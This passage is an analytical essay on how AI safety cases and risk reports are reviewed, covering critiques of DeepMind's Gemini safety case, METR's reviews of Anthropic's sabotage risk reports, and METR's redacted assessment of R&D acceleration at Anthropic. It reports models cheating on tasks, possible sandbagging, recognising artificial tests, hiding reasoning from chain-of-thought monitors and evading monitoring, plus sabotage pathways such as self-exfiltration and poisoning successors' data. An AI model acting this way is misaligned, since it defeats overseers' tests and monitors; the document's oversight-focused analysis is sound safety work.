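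Barrett and colleagues also write that any one of the four problems is enough to undermine confidence in a deployment. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a company with a poor reporting culture could still have tested a harmless model correctly. Good procedures on paper don't guarantee much either, as the Nimrod's safety case showed.

DeepMind provided some process assurance for Gemini 3 Pro. It checked samples of the test transcripts for errors, including an automated search for 12 kinds of failure in tests where the model acts as an agent. It also looked for sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by a model to appear less dangerous. It found transcripts in which the model recognised that its environment was artificial, but found no sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues had criticised the Gemini 2.5 safety case for giving no reason to rule sandbagging out.

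### Advice to developers

In a long appendix at the end of the review, Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer first state which decision a safety case supports and whether it is a justification for deployment, a sketch of a method or exploratory research. A sentence from DeepMind stating this would have resolved their main uncertainty about the purpose of its safety case. They also recommend that the developer identify the exact version of the model, the weakest parts of the argument and the evidence that would overturn it.

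For each test, reviewers should receive the prompts, the tools the model could use, the pass mark and the reason for choosing it. Where a test is meant to represent a real-world danger, the developer should explain why the results apply to that danger. Reviewers should also receive the missing engineering documents listed in the table above, targets for reducing each risk, and a plan that matches every safety requirement to a test. Ideally, they could run tests themselves and vary the conditions. If they can't, they should at least see sample logs, the output of monitoring systems, near misses and proof that the promised controls were operating.

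The appendix also recommends that a developer set an expiry date for the safety case and list the events that would reopen it. DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors for four months. A three-month review that began on the day of publication would have left one month to use the findings. By the time the actual review appeared, DeepMind had released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that this model almost always passed three situational awareness tests, including "max tokens", that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other tests were uneven, and DeepMind concluded that it remained below the alert threshold. But if most of the tests depend on the same insight, as Barrett and colleagues argue, a model that passes some and fails others may be situationally aware but lack some other skill. Developers also have commercial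 reasons to improve situational awareness, because it makes agents more useful.

The reviewers recommend that the company, rather than named employees, be the author of a safety case used for deployment. They reason that the company bears responsibility for the release and that individuals find criticism of their work uncomfortable. This conflicts with a process reviewer's need to know who wrote the argument and what they stood to gain, but a company could publish under its own name and keep the writers' names in its internal record.

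The appendix includes a request for evidence that people at the company use the safety case to understand risks and make decisions, but no specific request for earlier drafts or a log of internal objections. A developer could therefore supply every document on the list without showing whether a separate team had challenged the argument.

### The case for DeepMind

If the safety case was a research paper, some of the criticism is misplaced. Barrett and colleagues state that they applied the standards for a document that supports a deployment decision, but few people would expect a paper proposing new tests to include a hazard log or a formal acceptance of risk. A departure from the conventions of the reviewers' method is also poor evidence that a model is dangerous. However, the mismatch between the main claim and the text and the thin support for the premise about employees would be flaws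 in either kind of document.

DeepMind also made the criticism possible by publishing its argument and releasing its tests for others to use. The reviewers praised both decisions and called the safety case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models. They considered many of its shortcomings typical of the field. A developer that published only a paragraph of reassurance would have given them far less to criticise, even if its private reasoning was worse.

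Barrett and colleagues warn that criticism like theirs could discourage developers from publishing safety cases, and say they tried to keep it constructive for that reason. The risk is greatest when readers treat a long list of defeaters as proof that a company is less careful than its competitors. Reviewers can reduce this risk by separating errors in the argument from gaps that documents they did not see might fill, and by noting which competitors have published nothing comparable.

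## Anthropic's risk reports and the reviews published beside them

In October 2025 Anthropic published a risk report on its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, together with two reviews of it, one by an internal team and one by METR. Unlike the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, METR read the unredacted report and questioned the company's staff. In 2026 METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's risk assessments and wrote two versions of each review, so outsiders can see how Anthropic responded to some of METR's objections.

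### The pilot report

The report estimated sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model with unintended aims acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for both models. Its policy at the time would have required such a report only for more capable models, and the company treated this one as practice. Anthropic avoided the term "safety case" because it was estimating the existing risk, not arguing that the risk was below a limit set in advance.

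Anthropic considered nine ways in which a model could do such damage, including poisoning the training data of its successors, hiding weaknesses in code, copying itself out of the company's control and misleading government decision-makers. It made three general claims that counted against all nine. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

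Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team challenged the report internally. It criticised drafts over several rounds of revision, saw evidence that is not in the report, and wrote its own review. The team accepted the overall conclusion but doubted some of the argument and evidence. The report's authors largely agreed with both reviews, though not with every criticism. They thought more discussion might have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

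Few developers show outsiders their own staff's criticisms of a safety argument. DeepMind had listed some weaknesses of its safety case, but readers could not tell whether a separate team had found them.

### What METR received

An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the two organisations worked together. Anthropic gave METR:

- the report, with and without its planned redactions
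- an unredacted draft of the internal team's review
- samples of data from its earlier tests for unintended aims
- the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not reached a higher threshold for autonomy
- answers to METR's questions, in writing and in calls with staff

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on. One was that the company had not trained the model to hide an ability related to autonomy. Another was that it knew of no reason why its test results would be unusually misleading. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. The answers were much like attestations, except that METR could not publish them.

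METR then tried to check the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who spotted an error could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. This is better than OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, in which OpenAI chooses whom the assessor may meet. But METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this is weak evidence about a long list of technical claims, because no single employee is likely to know all of the details.

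METR compared the two versions of the report and judged the redactions small and reasonable. The redactions covered subjects such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters the data. The public text marks each redaction, and METR confirmed that the marks were accurate, so readers know that nobody silently cut other passages.

Some of the information withheld from the public version mattered to the argument. Anthropic relied partly on its experience with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which would be weak evidence about Opus 4 if Opus 4 were vastly more capable. Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much the effective computing power behind the models had grown, though METR could not verify the figure. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had shared the estimate.

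### A wrong answer about training

Claude Opus 4 can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. People or software can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. Monitoring works less well if training has punished the model for writing incriminating thoughts, because the model may learn to leave them out and behave as before. METR therefore asked in its checklist whether Anthropic had put any such pressure on the chain of thought.

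Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Its staff had misunderstood one another about how they trained the models. Anthropic revised parts of the report and changed some of its training practices. It later explained in the public documentation for its model Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had dealt with the problem.

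Supporters of process review can fairly cite this episode, because METR's questions exposed an error that a reader of the finished report could not have found. It is weaker evidence for keeping records. The error came to light because a reviewer could ask a follow-up question and someone at the company checked. A file of old drafts might have repeated the error, since the authors themselves were misinformed. The correction left the overall conclusion unchanged, and Anthropic had already deployed both models.

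### METR's disagreements

The correction strengthened METR's main objection. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that a model with a deceptive motive would therefore have revealed it somewhere. METR replied that keeping quiet about a motive may be a simple task, and that training could make it a habit that needs no written plan. For the same reason, the model might recognise that it was being tested, and behave well, without writing that down. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out.

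METR was also unconvinced by Anthropic's argument about reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Anthropic had trained against the cheating it caught, which might teach a model to hide its cheating. The company pointed out that mentions of cheating in the chain of thought had fallen at the same rate as the cheating itself. It argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to conceal its cheating, but METR saw no clear reason to expect that.

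METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the actions required for two of the nine pathways, sabotage of safety research and poisoned training data. METR noted that current models might be capable of such sabotage at a company that took no precautions.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. Its published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, but METR gives only the totals for that version, and some of the issues in the final version were new. Readers can tell that Anthropic dealt with many of the objections, but not what most of those objections were.

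When METR announced the review, it distinguished this kind of work from an independent assessment, in which an outside organisation builds its own case for or against a model's safety and may choose different dangers and tests. Here Anthropic chose the nine pathways and supplied most of the evidence, and METR critiqued the result. The difference matters most for dangers the developer has overlooked, because a reviewer who starts from the developer's list may overlook them too. METR considered whether the nine pathways were enough to judge the overall risk of sabotage, and thought they were. It also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer set out to game the review.

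### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

Anthropic promised in late 2025 to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the first, covering Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026, and METR began its official review the next day. METR sent a draft of its criticisms on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March.

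METR then kept its review of the first version and wrote another of the second, which it had not done with the pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the 11 February version, and a second review with the same title (2026) assesses the 3 March version. Both list the objections that METR dropped in between: two significant, six minor, and one that private messages had already resolved. The table compares seven objections across the two reviews.

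| METR's objection | Review of the 11 February version | Review of the 3 March version |
|---|---|---|
| The argument about training treated reinforcement learning as the main source of dangerous goals | Significant | Removed |
| The report did not state clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage | Significant | Removed |
| The report did not explain why poisoned data would have little effect beside ordinary training data | Minor | Removed |
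| Anthropic left out a test score because it distrusted the result | Resolved in private | Removed after Anthropic added information |
| The model may recognise that its tests are artificial | Significant | Significant |
| Anthropic had not fully tested how well the model can reason without revealing it | Significant | Significant |
| The report did not list an assumption about other AI developers' use of Claude | Significant | Significant |

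Anthropic could answer most of the objections that METR dropped by adding an argument or wording a claim more carefully. It had six days between METR's draft and the revised report, enough time to rewrite a paragraph but seldom enough to design and run a new experiment. The objections about artificial tests and hidden reasoning called for new experiments, and both remained. In each review, METR marked itself "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests.

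The last objection in the table doesn't fit this pattern, because Anthropic could have met it with one sentence. One of the pathways was sabotage inside another large AI developer. The pilot report had stated that its conclusions for later models depended on no such developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage. The Opus 4.6 report did not include this condition. In February, METR asked Anthropic to restore it, and it repeated the request in its review of the March version. Neither review gives Anthropic's reason for leaving the condition out, so a reader cannot tell whether the company rejected the point, forgot it or had no time to add it.

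METR also used evidence of its own this time. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found five attempts in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. It treated this behaviour as weak evidence that the models had some unintended aims and that Anthropic's tests might have missed others. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring even with its written reasoning switched off, and METR expected Opus 4.6 to be able to do the same. This evidence made the review more independent, although Anthropic had still chosen the pathways.

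The report left out methodological problems in one of its experiments, which Anthropic disclosed to METR privately. The experiment measured how well a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than its published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

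In another case, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. The public can read about this exchange but has to trust METR's judgement of what Anthropic told it.

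METR approved of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR did not review whether the report should have included the information that Anthropic shared only in private messages. Redaction marks show only where text was removed, so they don't reveal information that was never in the report.

### A survey of 16 employees

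The clearest record of an objection leading to a revision concerns the wording of a single survey result. In the section on automated research in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

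Five of the 16 participants did not answer "unlikely". According to the documentation Anthropic had published with the model, three of them thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five by direct message and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

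METR objected that a similar sentence in the sabotage report overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured the five participants. METR then believed that all five had changed their answers. When it reviewed the automated-research section in March and April, it asked for more detail and learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR now called the sentence inaccurate and raised a new, significant issue. It suggested reporting that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one had not directly answered.

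Anthropic apparently accepted the point. METR's updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), leaves out this objection because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also leaves out a minor objection that the report had omitted the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. METR (2026) recommends reading the original review, which covers the Risk Report as Anthropic first wrote it. Without the original review, a reader of the corrected report would not know that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

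The correction affected one of the 16 answers, and METR's other criticisms of the survey weakened the argument more. METR had read the questionnaire, in which the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would therefore have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 1%. The survey could not have detected the problem it was meant to rule out, which was also true of the scanners that examined the Boeing 787's batteries.

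Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The crucial question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. METR already doubted that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work, because of its own experiments on programmers' productivity.

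The follow-up resembled Rae and Alexander's "double dipping", because Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, Anthropic would not have noticed. METR read summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it did not see the actual messages. Anthropic could have reduced the bias by questioning all 16.

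METR raised two objections that a better survey would not answer. First, Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. Second, it had assumed that the danger began only with full automation. METR argued that if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even though people still chose the research direction.

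METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's original evidence. Under *Chenery*, an American court could not have upheld an agency's decision on grounds the agency had not given. A reviewer of AI models has good reason to use all the available evidence, since the public wants to know whether the model is dangerous. But METR's agreement is little evidence that Anthropic had good grounds for its conclusion in February.

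### How much of a process record this is

These documents come closer to a process record than anything available to the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case. They give the dates of late drafts, identify the critics, grade each unresolved objection by severity and, for the 2026 reports, list objections that revisions removed. Their main weakness is that all three reviews took place too late to influence the model's first release.

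| Document | METR's official review began | METR's review reached its final form | Position of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Already deployed |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February 2026 | Early March 2026 | In public use for weeks by the end of the review |
| Automated-research section | 6 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 | In public use for months by the end of the review |

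METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence, but a developer can obtain it only by releasing the model, which means taking the risk that the review is supposed to assess. A reviewer reporting before the release would have needed better tests from Anthropic or would have had to admit to more doubt.

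The published reviews reveal little about early drafts. METR mentions only in a footnote that a few of its staff commented informally on versions of the pilot report before the official review began. By August the authors had settled on a structure and a conclusion, and the reviews do not show whether either had changed before then. METR's 2026 reviews also do not describe what Anthropic's internal critics thought, although METR received drafts of those critics' reviews of both documents.

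There is also no list of tests that were planned and then dropped, although a few examples came to light by chance. One is the missing score in the table of objections, which came from a test of whether a model could misbehave so rarely that nobody would catch it in testing. Anthropic did not trust the result because it believed it had failed to bring out the model's full ability. When METR asked, Anthropic confirmed that the score was low. METR also records that it considered trying Anthropic's monitoring software on METR's own collection of bad behaviour by models. It dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because it decided the examples were too unlike what the software was meant to detect.

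The Opus 4.6 report also covers only eight of the pilot's nine pathways, omitting the one in which a model leaks information to sabotage its own developer. In the pilot, Anthropic had rated its monitoring for such leaks as weak. It may have had a sound reason to drop the pathway, since a leak from Anthropic leads to a catastrophe only if the world is safer when the company does well, which is debatable. Neither of METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report discusses the change, which readers can notice only because Anthropic published both reports.

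The decision-maker's reasons are missing. METR assessed whether Anthropic's arguments supported its risk estimates, but did not report who approved each model's release, what they had read, or what finding would have stopped them. Five of 16 staff first gave an answer that pointed to a higher risk, and it would be useful to know whether anyone who approved Opus 4.6 knew this before the follow-up messages went out.

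Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. For the pilot, Anthropic checked the review for confidential information and made no changes. In 2026 METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. Anthropic had a general right to veto the 2026 reviews, which METR hopes to replace with a right to make redactions only. METR was free throughout to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR (2026) explains that it publishes the earlier version of each Opus 4.6 review and recommends reading it first, which limits a developer's ability to get criticism removed by revising the report.

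### What Anthropic's policy requires

The sabotage reports grew out of an older version of Anthropic's safety framework. According to Anthropic (2026), that version required a written case about misaligned aims once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence and wrote the report anyway. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the framework with version 3.0, which introduced regular Risk Reports covering all of the company's deployed models.

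Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to publish its Risk Reports online, with redactions for sensitive matters such as training methods and the organisations it works with. Each report should explain why Anthropic believes that the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. The sabotage reviews lacked this commitment to give reasons for a decision. But a company can fully explain its decision without disclosing who disagreed or what the argument was before they objected.

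External review is a firm commitment only for very capable models. In general, Anthropic "aims" to have credible, independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. It promises a review by at least one expert and disinterested party once its models cross the threshold for automated research. They can do so in either of two ways:

- The models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
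- Progress in AI doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

The second condition is harder to meet than it may sound. If better methods and more computing power together normally make AI training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the speed means two years' progress in one, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic could therefore release a model well short of this point without an outside review of its Risk Report. METR's reviews of the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report went further than such a rule would have required.

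Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. It must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This partly addresses the problem of a developer picking its own critics, provided the trustees use the power. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that they had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report and thought they should request one next time.

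The internal challenges Anthropic plans for the same threshold focus on its methods and safeguards. It promises to attack its own techniques for auditing models, and to get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. These exercises could well produce defeaters, but they differ from the Alignment Stress-Testing Team's work on the pilot, which criticised the report's argument as a whole. Employees can report possible breaches of the policy, and since early 2026 they can also inquire about them informally. But an employee who thinks a risk estimate is too low may not be alleging a breach.

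Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work once it reaches this threshold, and to have AI systems search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles. The logs are not designed to record how a Risk Report was developed, but if Anthropic let an outside reviewer search them, the reviewer might find tests that the company ran and never reported.

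## METR's work inside Anthropic and the redaction of its evidence

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised arguments the company had already written. During 2026 it also began making its own assessments from companies' internal data. This gave METR better evidence, but much of it was confidential. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative before METR published its assessment of the company's research in November 2026.

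### A pilot with four companies

METR first tried this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chain of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report on all four.

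METR assessed each company as a whole, not a particular model, and designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, regardless of what the companies were releasing. METR finished all three of its earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports after the models were in public use. A periodic assessment can also cover models that a company uses internally but has not released.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor changes in response. But a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined, read its private report and withdrew. Three clean red-team exercises are weak evidence for a similar reason if the developer could have hidden seven others.

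METR also let the companies remove or anonymise non-public information, and mentioned these redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It says it seldom contested redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says it made these choices because its work depends on good relationships with the companies it assesses. It stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

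### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous abilities could appear before a company has prepared for them. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

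METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That makes roughly six person-months of work, compared with four for the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. The two reviews differed much more in access. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors), quotes METR's summary of what it received. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for internal models and historical data on the efficiency of its training methods. METR also saw how much computing power the company used for training, how many people worked there and which of them had contributed to its progress. It read internal surveys, forecasts and documents about research that AI systems had done by themselves,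 and interviewed about 15 key staff.

The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed in advance, but excluded particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. METR worked most closely with two employees, whom it believes to be the best-informed people at Anthropic on this question. They collected data, analysed it and commented on METR's work. Their help probably saved METR from many mistakes, but it also meant that two people could influence both the evidence and how METR interpreted it. Leveson's worry about regulators who adopt the mindset of a safety case's writers applies here too. METR describes its "pipeline of information" as relatively narrow, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

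METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, so the assessment does not verify the division. METR did at least disclose that the check was planned and abandoned. Most readers of a finished safety case would learn less than that about a dropped test.

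METR's disclosures about its own staff are similarly useful. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR relies on donations and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove.

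### The estimate

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as benchmark problems with clear goals and checkable answers. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main evidence in the public report comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

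The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it is based on only one way of doing the analysis. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

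METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those who used its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR found such answers hard to interpret. Even if they are accurate, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

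Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and their results contradict the argument that progress jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could make that argument. Anthropic's documentation for one of its Haiku models had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the newer internal results raised the estimate to 1.9. An outsider without access to the internal models could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion even by reasoning correctly from the public scores.

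The result surprised METR's team, which had expected further improvements to become harder to find and progress to remain dependent on growth in computing power. Most of the staff who worked on the project now think Anthropic's pace has about doubled, though some disagreement remains. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because it went against the team's expectations.

METR is less sure about its forecast. It saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the following 12 months, but its understanding of these possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The conclusion might have changed again if METR had stayed longer or if Anthropic had granted the requests it refused.

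### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the version that METR published. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any findings depended significantly on it. Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

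The redactions included a detailed description of the data, so readers have only the summary. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret, so METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the table and its notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction important to its conclusions, so readers can learn the subject of the missing evidence but not what it showed.

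The redaction of the estimates of algorithmic progress is probably a serious loss. Algorithmic progress means getting more ability from the same computing power by using better methods. If training compute did not drive the acceleration, better methods are an obvious possible cause, and a direct estimate of their rate of improvement would be a good check on the benchmark trend. Without it, readers have a trend that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and METR's assurance that other evidence supports a figure near two. They also lack separate estimates for the different stages of training, which might show where AI helps most.

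METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This need not be a great problem for a simple fact. If METR had seen figures showing that Anthropic's training compute grew steadily, an honest and competent witness would be enough, and an attestation from Anthropic could support the claim. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers who fully trust METR's honesty could still have drawn a different conclusion from it.

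thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, since METR found it more informative. However, evidence can be informative because it corrects a false impression, and METR's staff disagreed with one another after seeing all of it. The safest inference for a reader is that METR's central estimate rests on more than the benchmark trend, without assuming that the rest would convince everybody.

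### The two versions of the August Risk Report

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It concerns the report Anthropic had issued in August and covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

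The public version of the August report had been more reassuring about the pace of research. In it, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

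Brinsa also reports that METR calculated from the private figures that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR therefore thought the public report would have been more informative if it had put the figure at about two. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not false. But a reader would have thought the company had ruled out a doubling, when its staff had written that one was plausible. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with its survey of 16 employees, when it counted a missing answer as a "no". In both cases the published wording overstated the certainty of the evidence and made the models look less worrying.

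The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its Risk Report under two conditions, one of which is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. The difference is unimportant for safety in itself. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after reading the November assessment that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

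Her reading depends partly on which speed the policy refers to. Anthropic's statement in August was about how much AI assistance sped up its research. METR's estimate compares the overall pace of progress with an earlier period, and includes causes other than AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Someone could therefore accept METR's central figures and still believe that AI alone had not doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

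Internal access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The private version was closer to METR's own judgement about the threshold, and in it Anthropic's staff had already written down the most important doubt. METR (2026) had concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, but a reviewer with only the public text of the August report could not have known that Anthropic shared some of this doubt. METR was allowed to publish the discrepancy, and states that it describes every redaction that mattered to the review. However, METR had the advantage of hindsight, because it had seen three more months of progress by the time it judged the models of 15 July.

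### The argument over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic kept the causes of the acceleration secret because the information was commercially sensitive and because it might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the tradeoffs.

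The second reason is serious. If a particular training method had produced much of the acceleration, a published account of it would help every competitor. They might also infer from an estimate of algorithmic progress alone that large gains were available and worth looking for. Publishing some of the evidence that would best inform the public about the risk could therefore also increase that risk.

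The same redactions would serve a company that cared only about its commercial advantage. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped competitors. METR has seen it, but warns that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. So if METR does not object to a redaction, that is only weak evidence that Anthropic needed to make it.

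Commentators disagreed about whether the bargain was worthwhile. Brinsa complained that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence". thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. The Indian Express reports a broader criticism, which does not depend on the redactions, that Anthropic's approach to safety is contradictory because the company calls for a slower pace but appears to be accelerating its own research.

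Others could review the redacted evidence without Anthropic making it public. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi agrees and thinks Congress should ask for the full report. Lawmakers could then examine the missing evidence without giving it to competitors. Anthropic could also let a second evaluator read the unredacted report and publish its own judgement. This would be especially useful where the evidence is ambiguous, since METR's conclusion would be more convincing if another evaluator reached it independently from the same data.

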